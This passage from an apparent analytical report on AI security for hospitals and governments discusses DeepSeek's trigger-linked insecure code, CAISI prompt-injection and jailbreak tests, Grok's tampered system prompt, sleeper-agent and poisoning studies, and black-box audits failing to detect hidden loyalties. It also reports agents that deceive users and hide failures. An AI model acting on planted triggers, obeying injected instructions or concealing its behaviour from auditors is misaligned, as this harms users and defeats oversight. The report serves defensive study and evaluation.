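CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so DeepSeek may have trained the model to treat certain subjects as bad. The model could then have learned a broader association than its developers intended. In a related effect called *emergent misalignment*, a model trained to behave badly in one narrow way can also behave badly in unrelated tasks. A word such as "Uyghurs" in the system prompt might make R1 more likely to do careless work of every kind.

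This guess is plausible, but CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to test it. The think tank FDD (2025) wrote that China's top models "act on" the Communist Party line, which suggests a purpose that the experiment cannot show. An increase of 82 flaws per 1,000 programs also seems small for an attempt to sabotage Tibetan factories, although a deliberate backdoor could be designed to look like an accident.

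Whether the flaw is deliberate matters for deciding whom to blame, but much less for the buyer. If the administrators' page of a clinic's website has no login, a thief can open it regardless of why the login is missing. An unintended flaw can be harder to deal with, because the model's developer may not know about it and has no list of the words that trigger it. The groups most exposed to this flaw, such as Uyghur organisations abroad, also have particular reason to fear surveillance.

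An American hospital will probably never mention Tibet in a system prompt, so for most buyers the more important number is the 19% rate of insecure code without such political triggers. CrowdStrike chose tasks in which security matters, so the rate may not apply to all the code R1 writes, but a hospital that uses the model to write a patient portal should have somebody check the code. Hospitals with smaller machines might use a distilled version of R1 instead, but CrowdStrike found that a 70-billion-parameter version often showed an even stronger bias than the full model.

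### How CAISI tests for hijacking

Insecure code is a problem for institutions that use a model to write software, and hijacking for any institution whose agent reads material from outsiders. In September 2025 CAISI, part of the US standards institute NIST, published tests of three DeepSeek models and four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI did not use the developer's service to test the DeepSeek models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

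In a hijacking test, evaluators give an AI agent an ordinary task in a simulated workplace, hide a malicious instruction in something it has to read, and check whether it follows that instruction. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, followed such instructions 12 times as often as agents built on US frontier models did on average. In the simulation, some sent phishing emails, some downloaded and ran malware, and some gave away users' login details.

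Attacks succeeded twelve times as often against the DeepSeek model as against the American models on average, but that ratio doesn't give the actual rates, which could be 12% and 1%, or 60% and 5%. Since DeepSeek's rate cannot exceed 100%, the American average must have been about 8% or lower. The ratio is also for the best of the three DeepSeek models, so a hospital that still runs the original R1 it installed in February 2025 has a model that did worse.

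CAISI's announcement also reports that R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when the evaluators used a common *jailbreak*, a way of phrasing a request to get round a model's refusals. The US models complied with 8%. People sometimes confuse this result with the hijacking result. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* gives the 12-fold hijacking figure as a measure of jailbreaking. The hijacking test is more important for a hospital with honest staff, because a jailbreak comes from the user, while a hijacking targets the user and could arrive in incoming mail.

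### A Chinese model that did better

In June 2026 the Chinese developer Z.AI released GLM-5.2, which was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes tests of agents that worked with invented emails, calendars and documents. In the first test, the evaluators had 31 publicly available attacks, four harmful tasks and three places to hide an attack (an email, a calendar event or a document). To imitate an attacker who prepares in advance, they found which attack worked best on a practice set for each of the 12 combinations of task and hiding place, then tried that attack on new scenarios.

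None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. In the second test, a program searched for attacks tailored to each model by trying one candidate after another and keeping the best. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. Because this test was much narrower, with one harmful task, one hiding place for the attack and five runs per model, CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open models.

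The gap between the two tests also occurs in non-Chinese models. A developer can train a model to resist public attacks, but a determined attacker will then look for new ones. In earlier advice on designing these tests, CAISI describes an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted the old attacks well. New attacks that the evaluators wrote for it succeeded much more often.

CAISI tested the closed models with the additional safeguards that their suppliers had switched on for the public, but ran GLM-5.2 from its weights on CAISI's own servers. This fairly compares subscribing to a hosted model with downloading GLM-5.2 and adding nothing. It is a less fair comparison of the models themselves, because a hospital with good technical staff could put filters around GLM-5.2 too.

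### Persistent attackers

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. At least one attempt succeeded against each model. Success rates differed sharply between models, and more capable models were not consistently safer.

Attacks that worked on the most robust models also tended to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. An attacker could therefore develop an attack against a robust model and reuse it on many others.

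A simple calculation shows how much a more robust model is worth. If each attempt has the same chance of success, p, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one attack in 100 works on model A and 12 in 100 work on model B, an attacker who sends a hospital 20 hostile letters has an 18% chance of hijacking A and a 92% chance of hijacking B. After 300 letters, the chances are 95% and almost 100%. Choosing model A gives the hospital more time to notice failed attempts, but the hospital still has to limit what a hijacked agent could do.

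### What later tests covered

CAISI has published evaluations of several other Chinese models, but most of them covered the models' abilities and not their resistance to hijacking.

| Model | Report published | Hijacking tested? | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Yes | Best of the three hijacked 12 times as often as US frontier models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | No | Heavily censored in Chinese, much less in English |
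| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | No | About eight months behind the best US models |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Yes | Resisted all public attacks, but not all tailored ones |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | No | Completed a simulated network attack once in ten attempts |

All these tests may miss differences in how a model behaves across languages. CAISI (2025) found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points when asked politically sensitive questions in Chinese, but only 7% in English. The prompts that CrowdStrike published are in English. Staff at a Chinese hospital would write theirs in Chinese, and R1 might respond quite differently to sensitive words in that language.

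*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute, measured how well Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, could attack other computer systems. In a simulated break-in to a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. This ability should concern a hospital whichever model it uses, because attackers choose their own.

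The most recent result is from October 2026, when the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). If the model ignored instructions while working as an agent in a hospital, it could cause damage without any attacker. A model's newest version is therefore not necessarily the safest, even when its predecessor did well.

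### Whether CAISI is a fair judge

CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which openly wants American AI companies to win. Its head, Howard Lutnick, introduced the DeepSeek results with the words "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The government's AI Action Plan had ordered the evaluation. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* quotes Republican congressman Darin LaHood, who hoped the evaluation would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

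CAISI also keeps its hijacking benchmark private. This stops developers from training their models on the test, but outsiders can't check whether the scenarios were fair. Z.AI, the developer of GLM-5.2, published no hijacking results of its own for the model.

Later findings make it harder to believe that CAISI simply produces the results its government wants. In 2025 it reported that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in May 2026 CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. Two months later it reported that GLM-5.2 had resisted every public attack CAISI tried. CAISI's measurements therefore deserve a good deal of weight as evidence, even though Lutnick's comments deserve little. The main reason for caution about the 12-fold figure is now that it describes models DeepSeek has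 since replaced.

### Country of origin as a guide

The tests point to large differences in security between Chinese models. GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than the other open-weight models that CAISI tested. In July 2026, the security company F5 Labs' *Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* measured how easily common prompt injections and jailbreaks work, and also found substantial variation among Chinese models. This is unsurprising, since a wide range of organisations is behind these models, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. Chinese and American models also share some faults. The Star's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026) reports that agents running on Chinese models deceive users and conceal failures in the same ways that have caused alarm about American ones.

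A model's country of origin isn't always clear, either. The distilled R1 in CrowdStrike's experiment is a version of the American company Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. It had the same bias as R1, often more strongly.

A model's country of origin still matters to buyers. If CrowdStrike's explanation is right, Chinese law indirectly caused R1's flaw, and other developers who train their models to satisfy the same law may have produced similar flaws. That would be a good reason to repeat the experiment on Kimi and GLM. Origin matters more for a hosted model than for a local copy, because the supplier's government may be able to demand users' data. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, claims that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a Chinese military company.

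The best argument for considering a model's country of origin is that nobody can test for everything. CrowdStrike found the effect it reported only because it guessed which words to try. For untested risks, a buyer has to rely partly on trust in the developer, and it is reasonable for the Pentagon to trust a company in Hangzhou less than one in California. A clinic in Addis Ababa might have no strong reason to trust either. For risks that evaluators can measure, such as hijacking, a recent test of the exact model is much better evidence than where it was made.

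### What the US ban reaches

The broadest US restriction so far is Section 1532 of the defence law for fiscal year 2026, which Congress passed in December 2025. According to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), the Pentagon must exclude DeepSeek's models from its systems and devices and remove any already there. The ban also covers AI from High Flyer, DeepSeek's parent company, and systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea generally. The defence secretary can grant exceptions case by case, for example for scientific research. The law also bars intelligence agencies from using DeepSeek, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*.

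Contractors may not use the banned models on defence or intelligence contracts. The law firm Freshfields points out that contractors will have to investigate where a model came from and who owns its developer.

The ban depends on who made a model, not on how it performed. It covers GLM-5.2 despite that model's good results, but would not cover an American open-weight model that failed every hijacking test. This makes the ban simple to apply, and it addresses the risk of undiscovered faults, but it does not help an agency choose among the models it may still use.

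Section 1532 also leaves out most of the institutions that might adopt DeepSeek, including civilian agencies, state governments, hospitals and companies without defence work. LaHood's bill would cover more government devices, but not private hospitals. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a different approach, in which the government would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

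Private companies have meanwhile continued to use Chinese models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, have used them for work such as customer assistance and coding. Two committees of the House of Representatives used these companies as examples in a November 2026 investigation. The committees found that low cost, easy customisation and nearly frontier-level performance had attracted American buyers, much as they had attracted Chinese hospitals (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

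Banning a model does not protect an institution from attackers who use it. The committees cite public reports that a hacker used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model to break into several large South Korean banks in autumn 2026.

Renamed models also make any ban harder to enforce. A company can train an open-weight model a little further, rename it and build it into a product without mentioning the original. The committees warn that such copies are far harder to trace than equipment. A small hospital that buys a ready-made assistant may be running DeepSeek without knowing it. If so, neither a ban nor a published test result will help the hospital until it asks the supplier which model the assistant uses. F5 Labs advises buyers to verify where a model came from, keep to a version they trust and test it in isolation before connecting it to anything.

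## Planted behaviour and hidden loyalties in AI models

DeepSeek probably didn't intend R1 to write insecure code, but somebody could deliberately plant a similar fault in a model that many institutions then use. Nearly everything researchers know about this danger comes from experiments. The best-known real incident involved Grok, which the US government later offered to its agencies for 42 cents. Somebody had changed the model's instructions but not its weights.

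### The change to Grok's instructions

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, an employee of xAI changed the system prompt of the version of Grok that replies to posts on X, Elon Musk's social network. For a few hours, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever people asked. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked only for a player's statistics.

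Users noticed quickly because the replies were public and made no sense. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got an answer about attacks on white farmers. A chatbot's answers normally vary, but Grok's kept making almost the same points. She concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the response, according to the Associated Press article *Elon Musk’s AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa’s racial …* (2025).

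xAI fixed the fault the same day and explained it late the next day. The company said an employee had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against company policy. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes its admission that the change had "circumvented" the usual review. Outsiders have only xAI's word for this. Musk had often made similar claims about South Africa, so it would be useful to know who wanted the change, but xAI's account doesn't settle that.

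It was also the second such incident in three months. In February, an employee had told Grok to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. An xAI co-founder said at the time that the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation. After the May incident, xAI promised that staff would no longer be able to edit the prompt without review, and it published Grok's prompts on GitHub, as The Decoder (2025) reported. Review does not help much if the reviewers approve a bad edit, and although outsiders can now criticise the published prompts, they still have to trust that the running service uses them. Two months later Grok praised Adolf Hitler, and xAI took it offline for a time, according to PolitiFact.

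### Instructions and weights

An employee at xAI could change Grok's answers overnight by editing its system prompt, and a colleague could reverse the change by restoring the old text. Altering a model's weights takes an attacker more work, but the change is also harder to undo.

| | Altered instructions | Altered weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who could do it | Anyone able to edit the prompt | Anyone able to change the weights or get material into the training data |
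| When it takes effect | Immediately | After training and release |
| Can a person read the change? | Yes | No |
| Repair | Restore the old prompt | Retrain or replace the model, including every downloaded copy |

An attacker could combine a backdoor in a model's weights with a doctored system prompt. Banerjee and Aarne point out that the prompt could contain the phrase that triggers the backdoor. Someone who read the prompt might see nothing worse than an odd phrase.

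A customer can check whether an attacker has replaced a model's weights by comparing their digital fingerprint with the one the developer published. This check would not reveal a backdoor that was in the weights from the start. Fingerprints are also little use during training, because the weights change constantly.

A hidden instruction can also sit outside the prompt and the weights. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, lists an agent's saved memory, document collection and plug-ins as other places where one can be hidden. An institution that replaced its model but kept the old memory could reintroduce the hidden instruction.

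Grok's users were lucky that the change was clumsy enough to notice. Golbeck thought that whoever made it had accidentally caused the response to appear far more often than intended. If Grok had given the response only to people who asked about South Africa, many of them would probably have taken it for an ordinary answer.

### Sleeper agents

In 2024 Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and colleagues trained models, which they called *sleeper agents*, that behaved well except under one condition. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes the best-known example, a model that wrote sound code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when the prompt gave it as 2024.

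The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training. They showed the models examples of good answers, rewarded answers that people preferred, and used adversarial training (searching for bad behaviour and training the model against it). The backdoors survived all three. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse, because the models learned to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they passed the tests and still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

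Hubinger's team had full control of the training, so the study shows what an insider could do and how hard it would be to undo, but not that an outsider could plant a sleeper agent or that any company's model contains one. The models are also old, and developers have changed their training methods a good deal since.

### How much poisoned text it takes

An outsider's main opportunity to plant behaviour in a model is the text that developers gather from the web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker needed about the same number of poisoned documents to affect large models as small ones. Researchers had assumed that larger models would require more, because they train on more text. The team, from the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with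 between 600 million and 13 billion weights. It put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data and checked whether a trigger made the model write gibberish.

With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per weight, so

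poisoned share = (250 × 1,680) ÷ (20 × number of weights)

This comes to 0.0035% for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Gibberish is simple to plant and easy to notice. Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, they taught a model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German in response to a trigger, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. Today's largest models also have far more than 13 billion weights, and nobody has published the same test on models that large.

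Developers filter their training data too. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text in the training data of a model with 5 trillion weights. An attacker who needed 250 documents to get through would have to publish

250 ÷ (1 − 0.999) = 250,000 documents

They present this as a reason to worry, because 250,000 documents would still be a tiny fraction of the training data. But the filter also forces the attacker to plant a thousand times as many documents, and 250,000 similar documents would be much harder to hide than 250. The calculation also assumes that 250 documents would be enough for a model almost 400 times larger than any that Souly and colleagues tested.

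### Whether the behaviour survives later training

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) addressed a question that Souly and colleagues had left open. The researchers trained three small models from scratch, poisoning 0.1% of the first training text, and then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. They tested whether these agents would run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared.

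One kind of trigger was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was ordinary text that would appear in a targeted organisation's own files. The table shows how many of the test prompts led the agent to issue the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Number of weights | Ordinary text | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
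| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

An agent that obeyed in only about 8% of attempts would have a roughly 93% chance of obeying at least once in 32 attempts (1 − (1 − 0.08)³²), so the 92.7% figure does not mean that the agent obeyed nine times out of ten. The true average may be higher than 8%, because some prompts probably worked much better than others. Even 8% is enough for an attacker, because an agent in regular use encounters the same kind of text repeatedly.

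Without the trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples. They also did as well as clean models on tests of general ability. Among the 4-billion-parameter models, the poisoned ones averaged 58.5% and the clean ones 58.3%. An institution that chose its model by such tests would have no reason to suspect poisoning.

The main results came from poisoning 0.1% of the training text, or about 100 million tokens, some 240 times the amount in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The largest model still sometimes showed the planted behaviour when the share fell to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in those documents.

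Hu and colleagues warn that larger models may be more vulnerable, but *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (July 2026) found evidence of the opposite. It measured how far planted online discussions could make a model prefer one named thing to another. After later training, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights kept less than 15%.

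These results may not conflict. A general preference can show up in many ordinary conversations, so later training has many chances to correct it. A backdoor shows up only when its trigger does, and clean training data may never contain that trigger. If this explanation is right, backdoors are harder to remove with later training. But both experiments used small models, and neither trend may hold in a model hundreds of times larger.

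### Poisoned medical data

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Daniel Alber and colleagues put false medical information into a popular training dataset (summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, 2025). *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful answers to questions designed to provoke them rose by 4.8% when only 0.001% of the data was altered.

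The effect is modest. If the 4.8% is a relative increase, a model that previously gave 200 harmful answers to 1,000 such questions would give about 210. If it means percentage points, the model would give 248. Either way, the harm could add up if the model answers millions of questions, and a single doctor would probably not notice the increase.

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests. This is expected because those tests cover a wide range of subjects and an attacker needs to poison only a few. If three questions in a test of 1,000 concern the poisoned topic, getting all three wrong lowers the score by 0.3 percentage points, a drop small enough to look like chance. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* therefore argues that hospitals should not treat standard test scores as their main evidence of safety, and should also test models against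 deliberate misinformation.

Alber and colleagues proposed a screen that checks a model's answers against a *knowledge graph*, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were in fact harmful. A hospital would probably see many more false alarms, because harmful answers should be rarer there than in a test. Suppose half of the test answers were harmful. The screen would then have wrongly flagged about 21% of the good ones. If only one answer in 100 were harmful in a hospital, then for every 10,000 answers,

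correct alarms = 100 × 0.919 ≈ 92

false alarms = 9,900 × 0.21 ≈ 2,080

Doctors would soon ignore a screen whose flags were wrong more than 95% of the time. The screen could still be useful if the software sent flagged answers to a second check before a doctor saw them. It would also catch some accidental errors, because it compares answers with accepted knowledge, whatever caused the error. But it would probably miss a true answer that leaves out something important, such as a patient's allergy.

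The study was a simulation, and nobody has shown that a hospital's current model contains planted medical errors. The opening example in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* is also invented, though readers could mistake it for a real case. In it, a hospital network's AI misses early lung cancers for years because an insider planted about 250 images. *Embracing Large Language Models* describes prompt injection as often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data for assistants that read documents or take actions. That is probably right for most hospitals, since an attacker can send a letter containing malicious instructions today, without waiting for a developer to train a new model.

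### Sabotage, bias, backdoors and loyalties

In their report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, Banerjee and Aarne divide deliberate attacks on a model into *sabotage*, which makes it perform worse, and *subversion*, which makes it serve the attacker. Subversion comes in three forms.

| Attack | What the model does | How hard Banerjee and Aarne think it is to detect |
|---|---|---|
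| Sabotage | Works less well, or costs more to run | Fairly easy, because performance drops |
| Ideological bias | Slants its answers on political subjects | Fairly easy, because testers can keep asking about those subjects |
| Backdoor | Misbehaves under a particular condition | Hard, because it can stay dormant during tests |
| Secret loyalty | Looks for ways to serve one actor in many situations | Hardest, because the model may conceal its aims |

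The Grok incident comes closest to ideological bias, although an instruction caused it rather than poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that people disagree about what a neutral answer would be, so tests for bias can easily become political. They also think a bias would be much harder to remove than to detect, because developers would have to trace it to particular examples among trillions of tokens.

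The 2026 report describes a full secret loyalty as a future danger. In its assessment, models still lacked the intelligence, independence and awareness of their own situation to scheme for someone, but this could change soon. Poisoned data that would have produced a simple bias in an older model could produce scheming in a newer, more capable one. The report leaves open whether an outsider could create a secret loyalty by poisoning web pages, because the attacker cannot control which pages the developer uses or exactly what the model learns from them.

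Banerjee and Aarne consider foreign states the most likely attackers, followed by insiders and terrorist groups. They also list AI agents that might one day tamper with their successors. Among insiders, they single out senior executives, who can often override security controls and influence the people meant to review them.

They don't count criminals among the main suspects because they expect tampering with a model to bring criminals little profit. This reasoning looks less convincing after Hu and colleagues' experiment. A ransomware gang would want an agent that runs any command an attacker sends, and the attacker could rent out access to one.

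### One model, many agencies

Banerjee and Aarne begin their report with a fictional attack set in 2028. Chinese operatives poison a coding agent so that it writes exploitable bugs only for American customers. Banks, defence contractors and government agencies use the code for nine months before anyone finds out, and then have to rewrite years of software. Banerjee and Aarne use the story to argue that one compromised model could harm many institutions at once.

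For that to happen in the US government, many agencies would have to use the same model. They do use the same few suppliers, and OneGov has given millions of officials access to those suppliers' products. But the orders are spread over several models, and GSA has not published a breakdown. Banerjee and Aarne rely partly on a survey in which 64% of federal employees used AI daily or several times a week, which their summary misstates as "over 60%" using it daily. The survey shows that AI is common in government, but not how many agencies depend on any one model or what they use it for.

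The model would also need enough access to do damage. Matsuoka stresses that a model with a planted behaviour can do only what the surrounding software permits. A compromised chat assistant could still mislead officials in 20 agencies, but it could not damage their databases by itself. A coding agent is more dangerous because other people run the code it writes.

Finally, the staff would have to miss the fault, which becomes less likely as more people use the model. If 300,000 officials each asked it five questions a day, a fault in one answer out of 10,000 would appear 150 times a day. Somebody would report an outburst about South Africa within hours, but a missing security check in a program would look like an ordinary bug to each of the 150 people who saw it.

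An attacker can make discovery less likely by choosing a rare trigger, but then the behaviour affects fewer agencies. Using ordinary text as the trigger makes this trade-off less severe, because the text can be common in the target's files and almost absent from everyone else's. The claim that planted behaviour is a security risk is most plausible for coding agents and other models that can take actions, and less plausible for assistants that only answer questions.

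Agents that write to one another could also spread a hidden instruction between agencies. Matsuoka works through an example, with invented numbers, of two groups of agents. The infection would die out in either group alone, but messages between the groups multiply the number of infected agents by 1.092 each round, so after ten rounds there would be about 2.4 times as many. Isolating the agents and limiting what they can store cuts the factor to 0.381, and the infection dies out. The example illustrates why an agency cannot judge its risk from its own system alone.

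Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy models from several developers and have the models check one another's work. OneGov already makes this possible. Such checks should work well against an insider at one company or a stolen prompt password. They would work less well against poisoned web pages, because several developers may have collected the same pages. Developers also train models on text written by other models, which can pass a fault along, much as DeepSeek's distilled model had the same bias as R1.

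### What auditors can find

In a *black-box* audit, auditors can only give the model text and read its answers. In a *white-box* audit, they can also examine its weights and internal calculations. Some auditors can also search the training data, which often helps more than either kind of access to the model.

In 2025 researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked several teams to find it. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, teams succeeded only when they had the model's weights and training data, and a team that could only ask the model questions failed. Because only one team worked under that limit, its failure may partly reflect its skill or luck.

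Later experiments used many more trials. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models with up to 32 billion weights to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held certain extreme views. Because of this condition, the behaviour falls between a backdoor and a full secret loyalty. It appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that were not.

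In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, from flattery to secret loyalty towards a country. Another AI model audited each one and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Experiment | What the auditor had | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Lamerton and Roger | Fixed sets of questions | 0% |
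| Lamerton and Roger | The same, plus the politician's name | 0–17%, depending on the model and method |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat and the best black-box tool | 58.0% |

Lamerton and Roger's auditors found nothing even when they knew what kind of user would trigger the behaviour. They also needed to know whom the model favoured, which a real auditor would have to guess from a long list of politicians, companies and countries. The 0% detection rate probably exaggerates the difficulty somewhat, because the planted behaviour was very narrow and was often absent when the auditors looked for it. It did not always appear even in conversations designed with full knowledge of it.

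Sheshadri and colleagues' auditor did better partly because some of the behaviours, such as flattery, appeared in ordinary conversation. Its success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. With the best tool, it succeeded in more than 80% of audits of models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, even when they had also received the more effective of two kinds of training against confessing. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all when they had also received that training against confessing.

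Tools that examined the inside of the model helped less than the best black-box tools. On one of the easier groups they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, and one tool made the auditor worse overall. Access to the weights may still be useful, because the AI auditor often failed to use good evidence that a tool produced, and human experts might do better. Lamerton and Roger also cite work in which a simple test of a model's internal calculations detected sleeper agents, though nobody knows whether it would work on a model trained to evade it.

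Searching the training data is the most promising method so far. Lamerton and Roger had an AI model rate how suspicious each of 100 random training conversations looked. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When 3.125% was poisoned, one of the top three was, which would still be enough to start an investigation.

But the studies of web poisoning used far smaller shares. To have a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned document in a random sample, an auditor needs about

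sample size = 3 ÷ poisoned share

If 3.125% of training documents are poisoned, an auditor has to read roughly 100 randomly chosen documents for a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one. At 0.00016%, the share for Souly and colleagues' largest model, the auditor has to read nearly 1.9 million and must still recognise the poisoned document. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even though the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked.

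An agency that uses a hosted model usually has access to neither the weights nor the training data. A hospital that runs an open-weight model has the weights, but seldom has the training data or anyone who could do a white-box audit. Both therefore depend on the developer, or on an auditor to whom the developer gives access, to check for planted behaviour.

### No confirmed backdoor in a major model

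As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a planted backdoor in the weights of a major deployed model. Matsuoka's review of the evidence up to 5 August 2026 found no public case of a dormant implant activating and causing damage across many systems. This finding is narrower, because a backdoor could exist without anyone having used it that way.

Banerjee and Aarne claim one real case, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories in 2025, DeepSeek trained R1 on it, and the text then let users get round the model's safeguards. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote. Confirming the claim would require showing that the text was in R1's training data and that R1 would have behaved differently without it, which is hard while DeepSeek keeps the data private. The claim is credible, because placing text on a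 public website is easy and Souly and colleagues showed how little may be enough. But it is one side's account, and it concerns users who wanted to break the rules, not an attack on unsuspecting ones.

The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring. Widespread and obvious sabotage would probably have been discovered by now, as the change to Grok was within hours, but a backdoor activated only by a rare trigger could have passed every black-box test described here.

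### An evaluator outside the executive branch

Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to do much more testing. They recommend exercises in which intelligence agencies attack AI companies' systems, voluntary security standards from NIST, a centre for sharing threat information, and new research programmes. All of these would be run by or through the executive branch, which answers to the president.

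The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expects the executive branch to look hard for models that secretly favour a foreign state or an AI company, because the branch would be a victim of either. But the think tank sees a conflict of interest, because officials have no such reason to look for a model that favours the president or their own department.

Government officials also have a great deal of power over the AI companies. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four of the companies. The Commerce Department decides on export licences for AI chips, other departments enforce competition law, and many agencies can't buy a product until it has a security authorisation. The foundation argues that nobody would need to give an improper order. A company whose business depends on officials' approval will learn to anticipate what they like, and it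 would be able to learn this from the tests themselves.

As a precedent, the foundation cites the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts about the pandemic. Two courts found this probably unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. The example shows that a White House may pressure technology companies. It is weaker evidence about hidden loyalties, because users could see that the posts were gone, and there is no public evidence that any administration has asked for a secret change to a model.

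The foundation wants Congress to set up its own evaluator, either in the Government Accountability Office or in a new body. The evaluator would test the models that the government uses, including the commercial versions common in congressional offices, and publish what it could. Until then, universities and charities could start testing the commercial models.

Some of the foundation's claims are overstated. It describes the government's evaluations as classified, but CAISI has published several, including its tests of DeepSeek and GLM-5.2. It also argues that companies would welcome outside tests because they could then truthfully tell an official that nobody could insert a hidden loyalty without detection. The 2026 audits suggest that this assurance would be false. An evaluator that could only query the models might miss most of what it was looking for, and its approval could lead people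 to trust a compromised model.

A useful evaluator would therefore need the weights and the training data, or at least supervised access to them. Companies would object that each additional person with access might commit theft or sabotage. They could reduce this risk by having evaluators work on company machines, but the evaluators would then have to trust those machines.

Congress is not neutral either. Whichever party controls it could press its evaluator to find bias in models that the other party likes. "Loyalty to the Constitution" is also no easier to measure than political neutrality. The Government Accountability Office has a better reputation for independence than most bodies in Washington, but its powers are currently narrow. When Ask Sage complained about the one-dollar offers, the office dismissed the case without considering whether the products were safe. To evaluate models,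 it would need new legal powers, technical staff and clearance to see classified uses.

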